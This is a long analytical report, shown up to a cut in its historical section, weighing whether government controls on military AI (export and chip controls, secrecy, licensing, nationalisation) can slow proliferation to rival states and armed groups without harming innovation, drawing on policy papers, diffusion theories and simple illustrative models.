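# Whether state control of military AI can limit proliferation without slowing innovation

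## What state control of military AI is, and what it is meant to prevent

State control of military AI is any means by which a government decides who may develop, hold, sell or use artificial intelligence that serves a military purpose. Governments have long controlled other weapons by running arsenals, licensing arms sales and keeping designs secret. The aim is to limit proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to states or groups that did not have it. Supporters of tight control want to keep such capabilities from rivals, armed groups and criminals. Critics make two causal claims that evidence can help assess: that control drives away the researchers and companies that progress depends on, and that the technology spreads anyway.

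### What counts as military AI

In this report, "military AI" means any AI that armed forces develop, buy or use. It includes software that helps commanders make decisions as well as weapons, as Vergun (2023) points out in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. The working definition of AI comes from the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which describes it as a machine's ability to do work that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. The United States launched the declaration in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November (Vergun, 2023).

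Military AI includes drones that can finish an attack on their own. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank from 20 kilometres away. Mex says the strike would have been impossible without AI-assisted targeting. Both armies jam the radio link between pilot and drone. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a fuller text of the same story, explains that the drone locks onto the image of the target in its camera and can keep flying towards it after the pilot has lost contact.

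In intelligence, for example, the US military uses the Maven Smart System to analyse data. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

In cyber operations, a model can search a program's code for flaws. Its findings can help the owner fix the program or help an attacker break into it, with no change to the model. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that large general-purpose models have such abilities by default.

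### Why AI is hard to hold

A technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual-use. Governments have controlled some dual-use technologies for decades, but AI is an awkward case, partly because companies build most of the notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 such models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them and universities one, five came from collaborations between the two, and other bodies produced the remaining two. OpenAI alone released 19. The count covers only publicly known models, so it would miss a secret government one. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study that the British government commissioned from RAND Europe, also find that private firms drive innovation in AI, for commercial ends. A government that wants the best systems must therefore buy from these firms, hire away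 their staff or take the firms over.

The other difficulty is that soldiers and civilians use the same models. In early 2026, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, offered modified versions of the public Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT products (Breaking Defense, 2026). The military edition of ChatGPT keeps its data inside a secure environment and does not use it for training (Fortune, 2026). Those changes protect the Pentagon's information, but they do not keep the model's underlying abilities from anyone else, because a closely related model is on sale to the public.

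Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that personal data companies collect for advertising can also help a military system find people to watch or kill. They conclude that military AI may need to be completely separated from commercial models. That would make control much easier, but it would also cut armed forces off from the companies that made 87 of those 95 models, a major drawback that the paper does not adequately address.

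In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that the unusually small gap between civilian and military AI gives governments a reason to restrict civilian research that they would leave alone in other fields.

### The instruments of control

Governments have six main instruments. Several are much older than AI.

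- State ownership or in-house development: the government's own laboratories or companies build the system, so no private party holds it. The US Army, for example, appears as the developer of a command system in a survey of military AI by Simmons-Edler and colleagues.
- Classification and secrecy orders: classification confines information that the government owns or controls to people with a security clearance. A secrecy order reaches private inventors too. It forbids them to disclose an invention and suspends the patent.
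- Export controls: a seller needs a licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreign persons. US rules can also reach foreign-made products, Khlaaf and colleagues note, if at least 25 percent of the content is controlled and of US origin. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so an engineer in California may need a licence to show a design to a colleague at the next desk.
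- Licensing before release: a developer must get the government's permission before it publishes a model or sells access to it. (The US order of June 2026 on AI models is, on paper, voluntary.)
- Contract terms: the government uses its position as a customer to set conditions on security, secrecy or use.
- Limits on travel and employment: the government forbids certain experts to go abroad, or to work for certain employers, without permission.

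Contract terms differ from other state controls because the supplier can bargain over them. In May 2026 the US War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement left out Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the department centred on that standard, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). They disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's models, so a contract can also let the supplier control the state.

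### How capability spreads

Much of the science behind AI is already public. Khlaaf and colleagues trace deep neural networks, which current models are based on, to work done between the 1960s and the 1980s. But people who read about a method still have to do the work of building something from it.

Open-weight release removes most of that labour. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, but running it takes far less computing power, as Lamberth and Scharre explain. A new holder can also adapt the model to a special purpose without repeating the original training. Stanford HAI found that unrestricted open-weight release was the second most common way to release a notable model in 2025, after access through an API, an interface that lets customers send requests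 to a model while the weights stay with the developer.

Sales include finished systems, chips and paid access to AI models. They matter most to countries that cannot afford to train their own models. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, commercial models have made military AI easier for smaller economies to acquire, partly because leading companies, including Google and OpenAI, dropped their early bans on military use.

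An AI model can spread without its developer's permission if someone steals or leaks it. Meta tried to limit access to its LLaMA model, but someone posted it on the message board 4chan.

Distillation is a subtler way to copy some of a model's abilities, without access to its weights. A rival sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. Khlaaf and colleagues infer from this and related attacks that restrictions on releasing weights are close to futile. That seems too strong, because the rival still needs computing power and skilled staff, the copy may fall short of the original, and a provider can cut off a customer it catches distilling its model.

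Staff who change employer or country take with them know-how that nobody has written down.

A rival can also develop the technology independently. Stanford HAI counted 30 notable models from Chinese organisations in 2025 and 50 from the United States. Quartz reported from the same index that the top American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. These figures don't show how much of the Chinese work was independent, since published research and distillation may have helped. The war in Ukraine is a smaller-scale parallel. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that since at least mid-2023 both sides have put growing effort into drones that recognise and follow a target. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that both sides were using AI-powered drones. Each side could develop them without the other's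 consent, though each can also study the drones it brings down.

The table shows how each instrument affects these routes. "Closes" means the instrument, if the government enforces it well, can stop the route for whatever the instrument covers. "Narrows" means it can stop or slow some of the traffic. A dash means it has little or no direct effect.

| Instrument | Publication | Open-weight release | Sale | Theft of weights | Distillation | Movement of staff | Independent invention abroad |
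|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership or in-house development | Closes | Closes | Closes | Narrows | Closes | Narrows | – |
| Classification and secrecy orders | Closes | Closes | Closes | Narrows | Closes | Narrows | – |
| Export controls and deemed exports | Narrows | Narrows | Closes | – | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Licensing before release | – | Closes | Closes | – | Narrows | – | – |
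| Contract terms | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | – | Narrows | – |
| Limits on travel and employment | – | – | – | – | – | Closes | – |

A government has no authority over foreign laboratories, so it cannot stop them from developing military AI independently. The most it can do is withhold something they need, and the obvious candidate is the advanced chip. The United States restricted sales of such chips to China in October 2022. Lamberth and Scharre think such a restriction can work even if some chips are smuggled, because a few are not enough to train a leading model. They also point out that it becomes less effective as the computing power needed for a given capability falls. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months. At that rate the requirement falls to a sixteenth in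 three years, so a chip control that puts a capability out of reach today may not do so for long.

State ownership and classification look the most powerful, but only for the systems they cover. They close so many routes to proliferation because they limit who holds a system. Companies hold most advanced AI, so to get the full benefit, a government would have to extend ownership or secrecy to work that companies now do for ordinary customers. Critics expect that extension to damage innovation.

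### Rival states and armed groups

Discussions of proliferation often don't distinguish between rival states and non-state groups such as insurgents, terrorists and criminals, even though the same control can work well against one and hardly at all against the other.

A large rival state has scientists, money, chips and spies, so it can use every route in the table. If a government refuses to sell to it, the rival can steal, copy or invent the technology. A licensing rule that keeps a model off the open internet may therefore barely hinder it.

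Few armed groups have the money or staff to train one of the largest AI models. Lamberth and Scharre cite estimates from about the time of GPT-4 that put the final training run of such a model at millions of dollars, possibly tens of millions, with costs rising steeply. Armed groups therefore depend on finished models that someone else has published, leaked or sold, so licensing models before release could do a good deal to hold these groups back. Chip controls would do much less, because a group only has to run a model, and many models run on ordinary equipment.

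Smaller states fall in between. They can buy military AI that they cannot build themselves, and Chatham House (2026) suggests that the current boom in defence spending and dual-use investment may help some of them catch up with the leaders.

Keeping military AI from armed groups also depends on what rival states do. If one country licenses its models strictly but a company in another country publishes the weights of an equally good model, armed groups have the capability anyway.

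### Delay abroad and innovation at home

No government can rule out independent invention, so state control cannot be expected to deny others military AI permanently. Black and colleagues propose a more realistic aim, advising Britain to "restrict, slow, or increase the costs" of military AI for its adversaries. The historical and recent cases are therefore judged first by how long control delayed the technology's spread.

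Measuring how much a control delays the spread of AI requires estimating how fast it would have spread without the control. Companies keep secrets for their own reasons, so spread is rarely immediate even then. Lamberth and Scharre estimate that open equivalents of OpenAI's text model GPT-3 and its image model DALL·E took 14 and 15 months to appear, although no government had forbidden anyone to publish them. A state that imposed secrecy on such a model and saw an equivalent appear after 15 months would have gained almost no delay.

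The other outcome is innovation at home, meaning the creation of new or better technology and its adoption by civilian or military users. Signs of damage include researchers leaving, firms avoiding government work, inventions that nobody builds on, and lost foreign sales. Control often comes with public money, which can raise innovation while the restrictions lower it, so a state programme can thrive even if secrecy did harm.

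The delay that control imposes on rivals has to be weighed against the delay it imposes on domestic developers. Suppose a rival would normally match a new system three years after its first use at home. If control delays the rival by two years and domestic developers by one, the lead grows from three years to four. If it delays both by two years, the lead is still three years, but the home country gets the technology two years later. This kind of lead doesn't apply to armed groups. Delaying them matters because it gives governments and companies time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that a new cyber tool could break into.

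## The arguments for and against tight control, and theories of how weapons technology spreads

Advocates of tight control disagree about whom to keep dangerous AI from. Some worry most about terrorists, others about China, and a few about the American companies that already have it. A policy strict enough to hold back a large state may be far more burdensome than the terrorist threat alone would justify.

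### The case for denying AI to terrorists

The fullest version of the security argument comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Put as premises and a conclusion (the numbering is not theirs), the argument goes roughly like this:

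1. Advanced AI will let small groups carry out attacks that once took the resources of a state, such as releasing an engineered disease or disabling a power grid.
2. Attackers have the advantage in these areas, so giving the same AI to everyone would not cancel out the danger.
3. Threats of retaliation do not reliably restrain terrorists, so governments have to limit what terrorists are able to do.
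4. Governments can do this, because dangerous AI depends on chips, model weights and user accounts, all of which someone can guard.
5. Governments should therefore keep such AI away from terrorists and small hostile states.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise, as an example of what a small group may attempt. In 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues think a similar group could do far worse with step-by-step help from an AI model, especially if it used a disease that spreads after a small release.

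The paper's case for tight control depends heavily on the claim that attackers have the advantage. For disease, the reasoning is that a cure takes much longer to develop than an outbreak takes to spread. Power and water systems are vulnerable because they run old software. Operators often cannot stop a plant to update it, and sometimes the company that wrote it no longer exists, so known flaws stay open for years, and an attacker needs only one. Where defenders have the advantage, the paper recommends letting a dual-use technology spread widely. It treats cases where attackers have the advantage but the harm stays local as open to debate.

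That rule covers only the few capabilities that could kill on a very large scale, not military AI as a whole. A drone that can finish its attack under jamming is deadly, but its harm is local, and the same paper urges states to build more drones.

The proposed controls are also selective. They start with chips because officials can count them. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their recipient, and inspectors would visit data centres. Software built into each chip would estimate the chip's location and shut the chip down if it was in the wrong country. Companies would guard model weights against terrorists and disloyal staff, while governments would agree to ban the publication of any model as skilled as an expert virologist. Companies would also check who their customers are before giving them access to the riskiest biological abilities.

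Hendrycks and colleagues, the best-known advocates of nonproliferation, would leave AI companies privately owned and fairly free. They reject nationalisation and prefer legal liability to a licensing system for developers. They also do not propose keeping model weights safe from Chinese intelligence, because they argue that security that good would take years and would drive Chinese researchers out of American companies.

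In *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, published in The National Interest, De Luca-Baratta and Curtis worry about a "spoiler problem", in which reckless countries and companies can take advantage of the restraint of careful ones. They propose a presidential order barring federally funded researchers, contractors and grantees from publishing code with potential combat uses unless the Commerce Department's export-control bureau grants a waiver. The order would mainly target algorithms that could both control a swarm of machines and interpret what the machines detect, since these could automate the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it.

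The order's effect would depend on what it meant by "contractors". If it covered only work that the government pays for, companies could publish most of their code as before. If it covered everything a contractor does, Google and OpenAI, which both supply the Pentagon's chatbot platform, might need permission to publish code they wrote for ordinary customers. A company that disliked this could give up its government work, the reaction that critics of control predict.

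### Two calls for government power with other aims

People often place two further proposals in the same camp, though neither has much to do with stopping proliferation.

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. Its specific measures are multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", the top rating in a system that gives defence orders priority over others. The recommendation doesn't call for state ownership or secrecy, although the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests both. A separate recommendation addresses the spread of technology, calling for more export-control staff and a task force on limiting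 China's access to advanced technologies.

The commission would pay American companies to go faster and restrict what China can get. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a race. They picture a desert compound that satellites could easily find, and expect China to sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. The commission did not propose a compound, but the worry about provoking China applies to any openly declared race.

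Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, wants the government to take over AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not stay in the hands of oligarchs while people's jobs and freedom are at stake. After some readers took this for a bailout, he wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He calls the matter a "sovereignty question" and proposes using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Confiscation without compensation would face an obvious legal obstacle, because the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

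Ackerman is concerned with who holds power at home. He objects to AI companies' growing place inside the national-security state, so he would hardly be content with a takeover that simply handed their models to the Pentagon. Public ownership would not by itself limit proliferation, because a government that owned a model for the public's benefit might well decide to publish it.

### The objection from innovation

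Adam Thierer argues against government ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and a "soft" kind in which the government takes shares in AI companies or a cut of their profits. Both were under discussion by June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large AI companies, and news reports described preliminary talks between Trump administration officials and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

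Thierer's main argument is that markets are a "discovery process". Nobody knows in advance which technical approach or product will work, so many firms try different things, and most of these attempts fail. Once the government is a co-owner, officials have to choose which firms to support and which solutions to develop, and they may rule out an experiment that would have succeeded.

This argument is a good reason to fear a single national AI project. It is weaker against an export control, which takes away some customers but lets companies try whatever they like at home, or against a ban on publishing one dangerous kind of model. Those measures can still harm innovation by reducing revenue or the exchange of ideas, but that claim needs separate support.

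Soft nationalisation could also undermine efforts to limit proliferation. A government with a share of a company's profits earns more when the company sells more widely, which gives the government a financial reason to relax its export controls.

### Control as bought time

The other main objection is that control cannot last. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, responded to Hendrycks and colleagues with a more specific explanation of why control cannot last.

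In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two things a government might try to restrict. One is the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given time. Reaching it keeps getting more expensive, and only a few organisations can afford to. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. This may be enormously expensive when a model first acquires it, but the cost then drops quickly. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

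Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because a group that wants to release smallpox only needs a model that works, even if it is two years out of date. As a capability gets cheaper, a government would have to monitor more and more people and smaller and smaller computers to keep denying it to such groups. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land comes under suspicion.

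A rough calculation shows how quickly the returns diminish. (It is this report's own.) Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every *h* months, and a control cuts the computing power that a group can obtain by a factor of *f*. If nothing else changes, the group has to wait

delay = *h* × log₂ *f*

months longer than it otherwise would. At the nine-month halving that Lamberth and Scharre give for image recognition, cutting a group's computing power to a quarter delays it by 18 months. Each further nine months requires the government to halve the group's supply again. The formula applies only to groups that train their own models. One that can download a finished model skips most of the wait.

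Toner concludes that governments should treat the interval before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see that a dangerous capability is coming and ends when bad actors can get it. During that time, a government can help utilities repair their software, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Better forecasts start the buffer earlier, and limited controls make it end later, so Toner supports delaying the release of dangerous models, though she objects to making permanent denial the goal.

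In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the buffer between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Open equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E took more than a year to appear. The two estimates measure different things, but if both are about right, the buffer that companies' ordinary secrecy provides has shrunk a great deal, and a government that wants a long one would have to create most of it.

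Kapoor and Narayanan expect attempts at control to escalate. Chip controls would not be enough, so officials would go on to restrict open-weight models, then paid access, and perhaps researchers' travel. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still undo these controls, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected its defences in the meantime.

### How the advocates answer

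Hendrycks and colleagues can accept much of this. Toner attributes to them the aim of preventing proliferation indefinitely, but the 14 April 2025 version of their paper describes nonproliferation as "not a permanent solution to malicious use", but a way to give policymakers time to strengthen society's defences. On that description, both sides want the same thing from control but disagree about how much of it to have and how long it can work.

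One argument for erring on the side of more control is that publication is irreversible. A government that restricts a model for a year and finds the fear exaggerated can lift the restriction, having lost a year of the model's benefits. But nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. This supports much more caution about a model that may be able to help make a biological weapon than about models in general, since a year without a useful technology is also a real loss.

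Old software is a weaker argument for tight control than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that attackers have an advantage if a water company leaves its flaws open for ten years, but a control that delays attackers by 18 months won't protect that company. A delay helps only if defenders use it to fix their flaws, and the slowest defenders, who most need protection, are the least likely to do so.

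Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful about defence. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and their makers published these tools freely. Defenders have benefited more, partly because they have better access to their own systems. This precedent is encouraging for a company like Google, which employs people to run such tools, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids may need a lot of help to do the same.

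The two sides have almost opposite targets for chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues want to track chips mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Toner thinks tracking is hopeless against anyone who needs only eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many organisations can train frontier models, which may take hundreds of thousands of chips. Toner seems right, since terrorists mostly need only to run a finished model rather than train one.

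To protect innovation, De Luca-Baratta and Curtis would expand a National Science Foundation pilot project into a closed exchange where registered developers could discuss sensitive work, and would admit allied countries with acceptable standards. American researchers would keep talking to each other while adversaries lost access. That would preserve some of the benefit of openness, but it would exclude unregistered people, who also contribute useful ideas to the field. Admitting more people would help with this but make leaks more likely. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis argue that, at the very least, slower adoption of autonomous weapons by adversaries would give American and allied forces time to adapt.

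### Three theories of spread

All these arguments rest on assumptions about how easily others can acquire a military technology once it exists. Political scientists have proposed several theories of how such technology spreads, and these imply that different parts of AI are worth controlling.

Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on what it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a new way of running a navy, so very few countries have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a group to reorganise its methods, and Horowitz found that some long-established groups, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted it while newer ones did. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the book to support the point that inventing something is not enough. Britain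 introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it better at the start of the Second.

The theory predicts that military AI will spread very unevenly. Software that lets a drone lock onto a target should spread fast, because it is cheap and a unit that already flies drones needs little extra training to use it. Both sides in Ukraine have it. A system that changes how a whole headquarters makes decisions should spread slowly even if anyone can buy the software, because officers have to give up procedures and sometimes authority. Horowitz has argued that military AI will spread faster if it stays close to commercial products, since civilian customers then pay for much of the development.

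Government restrictions can raise the price of a technology, but they have little effect on a rival's ability to reorganise to use it. They would therefore matter most for cheap tools that any small group can use without reorganising, which are also the hardest to restrict.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation is now much harder than it was a century ago. They dispute the common belief that latecomers can catch up cheaply by copying. Much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that engineers have it from experience and could not write it all down. A spy can steal the design of a jet engine without learning how to make one that lasts. Gilli and Gilli compare imperial Germany, which soon built battleships to match the British *Dreadnought*, with China, which struggled for many years to match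 the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage.

If they are right, the difficulty of copying advanced weapons already limits their spread, and controls on technology that rivals could not copy anyway have drawbacks and no benefit. But AI fits the theory only in part. Advanced chips, like jet engines, are hard to copy. So, to a lesser extent, is the training of a frontier model, because a team learns a great deal from runs that fail. Model weights, however, are usable by a thief who doesn't know how to train a model, although that thief could not make the next one. The theory therefore suggests guarding weights closely against groups that want one dangerous capability, and worrying more about experienced staff and chip-making equipment when the adversary is a rival state.

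Recent evidence from Washington goes against any strong claim that imitation is hard. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that witnesses told a House hearing in June that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, though others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models performed near the frontier and that "much" of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. Politicians who want action against China have reason to emphasise copying over Chinese skill. Still, near-frontier performance is hard to reconcile with the idea that copying barely helps a rival. Gilli and Gilli could reply that China can benefit from copying because it has many able AI researchers, and that a country without them would gain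 much less.

**Telling military from civilian uses.** *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, argues that whether states can agree to limit a weapon depends on two features of the technology: how easily an outsider can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely to detect cheating when the uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more commercial and military secrets when the technology is deeply integrated. Agreement is hardest when both conditions hold, because any inspection good enough to detect cheating reveals more than states will tolerate.

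In the 2021 essay *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre describes AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and points out that nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships. Even spending is hard to establish, because what counts as "AI research" is a matter of judgment. One outside estimate put the US Defense Department's AI research at about $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of its budget.

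Vaynman and Volpe write about agreements between states, but an official who licenses exports faces a similar problem. The chip that trains a translation model can also train one for targeting. Refusing every sale would hurt civilian customers and the companies that serve them, but if the official allows civilian sales, some of the chips may end up with an army. The theory predicts that controls on AI will either be leaky or hurt civilian users and businesses. This is a reason to focus controls on the few points where military and civilian uses do differ, such as a published model that has shown expert skill with dangerous viruses.

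Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a technical solution, which they call speculative, in which an AI system inspects a rival's code on site and reports only whether the code breaks the rules. This might protect secrets that human inspectors would inevitably learn, but both sides would first have to trust the system.

### An illustration of when control widens a lead

A simple model, made for this report with invented numbers, helps show what the two camps disagree about when the adversary is a rival state.

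A leading country advances at pace *g*. Control costs it a share *s* of that pace. Its rival advances at pace *r* through its own work and at a further pace *k* by drawing on the leader's, through publications, purchases, theft or distillation. Control stops a share *e* of this borrowing. Without control, the lead grows by *g* − *r* − *k* each year. With control, it grows by (1 − *s*)*g* − *r* − (1 − *e*)*k*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *ek* − *sg*, so control makes the lead grow faster only if

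*e* × *k* > *s* × *g*.

If *g* is 10, *k* is 4 and *e* is 0.5, control reduces the rival's pace by 2. If control also slows the leader by a tenth, the leader loses 1 and its lead grows. If it slows the leader by three tenths, the leader loses 3 and its lead shrinks. The table also includes a value of 5 for the rival's own work, which affects the size of the lead but not whether control increases it.

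| | No control | Control, *s* = 0.1 | Control, *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Rival's pace from its own work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rival's pace from borrowing | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Yearly growth of the lead | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The control breaks even when it slows the leader by *ek*/*g*, here a fifth of the leader's pace. Even a perfect control, with *e* equal to 1, would justify a slowdown of no more than two fifths. The leader usually has more to lose from its own slowdown than the rival has to lose from having less to copy, so a small slowdown at home can cancel out the benefit of a fairly effective control.

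Advocates of control tend to believe that *k* is large. The House Homeland Security Committee's finding supports them, although it doesn't quantify "much". But a large *k* doesn't guarantee a large *e*, because a ban on exporting weights will barely affect a rival that learns by sending questions to a public model. Gilli and Gilli's theory implies a small *k* for the most complex technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe's implies that raising *e* will usually also raise *s*.

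The model treats progress as a single quantity, but a rival may be ahead in drones and behind in chips. It keeps *r* fixed, although a country that can no longer buy a technology may spend more on inventing its own. It leaves out any public money that comes with control, and third countries that might supply the rival. It also does not cover whether either army can use what its engineers produce, which is Horowitz's main concern.

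The model also leaves out an effect that strengthens the case for control. It holds *k* constant, but a slower leader leaves less to copy. If borrowing falls in proportion to the leader's pace, the rival in the right-hand column gains only 1.4 from borrowing, and the lead grows by 0.6 a year instead of staying the same. That is still less than the 1 a year it would grow without control, but the slowdown at which control breaks even rises from a fifth of the leader's pace to a quarter.

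For an armed group that does no research of its own, *r* is zero and progress depends entirely on copying. The group's pace falls from 4 to 2 when control stops half the borrowing, and to 1.4 when control also slows the leader by 30%. While slower innovation weakens a country against a rival state, it delays the spread of the technology to an armed group like this. A government could get the same effect by banning the research outright, but that would also delay the tools its own hospitals and power companies need to defend themselves.

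## A theory of the trade-off, tested on US autonomous weapons

The United States has changed its approach to controlling military AI several times since the 1990s. Johansen and Kruck (2025), political scientists at LMU Munich, try to explain why in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*. They study the case of autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action.

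### Why expertise and control conflict

The competence-control trade-off is the claim that a government cannot maximise both the expertise of private developers and its own control over them. Johansen and Kruck take the idea from a general theory of how governments work through outsiders. They define control as developers neither underperforming ("shirking") nor developing or using technology in ways the government doesn't want ("slippage"). Slippage includes letting the technology reach a rival state, so control in their sense includes preventing proliferation.

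A company with rare expertise is hard to supervise, because officials can't easily judge its work or replace it. Strict supervision also makes the company less useful, because its engineers have less freedom to use their own judgment. A government can avoid this problem by hiring less capable developers or doing the work itself, but then it probably gets worse technology.

Most AI expertise is indeed in companies, as the count of notable models showed, and private spending on AI far exceeds the government's. Stanford HAI puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion in total from 2013 to 2024. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

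But the claim that a government "cannot maximise both" control and expertise does not imply that every increase in control reduces expertise. If an army hires enough engineers to understand what its contractor is building, for example, the army gains control and the contractor need not lose anything. The trade-off applies in full only once a government has made the easy improvements of this kind, and Johansen and Kruck do not show that the United States had.

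### The four modes of control

Johansen and Kruck classify policies by two choices. A government can command developers or persuade them, and it can build up its own capacity or write rules for other people's. That gives four modes:

- Collaborative capacity-building: the government and private developers pool their resources, and the government relies on shared interests to keep companies on its side. From 1983 to 1993 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, ran the Strategic Computing Initiative, which invested heavily in both public and private research.
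- Soft regulation: companies innovate largely as they like, under voluntary guidelines that the state does not enforce. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, drafted its ethical recommendations on AI with experts from companies including Google and Microsoft.
- Centralised capacity-building: the state develops its own expertise so that it can do without private developers. The Pentagon set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 partly for this purpose.
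- Hard regulation: the state still relies on private developers but binds them with detailed rules, checks that they comply and punishes them if they don't. The ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China is an example.

Most proposals for tight control of AI, including licensing and export controls, are hard regulation. Nationalising the AI companies would be an extreme form of centralised capacity-building.

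Which mode a government chooses depends, in this theory, on how fast technology is changing and how strong geopolitical competition is.

| | Moderate geopolitical competition | Strong geopolitical competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Collaborative capacity-building | Centralised capacity-building |
| **Strong technological change** | Soft regulation | Hard regulation |

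When competition with a rival is strong, a government shifts from persuading companies to commanding them, because officials become less willing to trust companies that may want to sell to that rival. When technology changes fast, the government shifts from building capacity to writing rules, because officials can no longer keep up with private laboratories.

The bottom right-hand cell is the least obvious, because a government under both pressures could instead pool resources with companies, much as the U.S.-China Commission's proposal for multiyear AI contracts would. Johansen and Kruck think such partnerships take too long to coordinate when technology is moving fast, and that the state then has little to offer industry.

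Under this theory, none of the four modes is likely to last. Each leaves the government short of expertise or control, and the resulting dissatisfaction leads to another reform.

### Four phases of American policy

Johansen and Kruck measure geopolitical competition by comparing American and Chinese military spending and looking at how US officials described China's intentions. They measure technological change by patents, the computing power used to train AI models, and policy reports' mentions of breakthroughs.

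In the 1990s the United States spent about 13 times as much on its armed forces as China did, and many policymakers hoped to bring a rising China into an American-led order. AI was near the end of a "winter", a period of slow progress and shrinking budgets. Both pressures were therefore moderate, and DARPA worked with academic and company researchers, as the theory predicts. The Strategic Computing Initiative ended without achieving its goal of artificial general intelligence, the Pentagon abandoned LOCAAS, a small weapon meant to circle over an area and find its own targets, and doubts grew about whether such partnerships worked.

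Johansen and Kruck describe the 2000s to the mid-2010s as a period of fast technological change and still only moderate competition, although the spending ratio had fallen to about 7 by 2010. The average yearly number of AI patents almost tripled between 2000 and 2010, and the American drone fleet grew forty-fold between 2002 and 2010. The government mostly left companies alone and tried to encourage them. DARPA's three Grand Challenges, held from 2004 to 2007, offered prizes for driverless vehicles and showed that machines could find their way through difficult surroundings. They also helped create a commercial industry. Within a few years, car and computing companies dominated the field, and the Pentagon had lost its lead.

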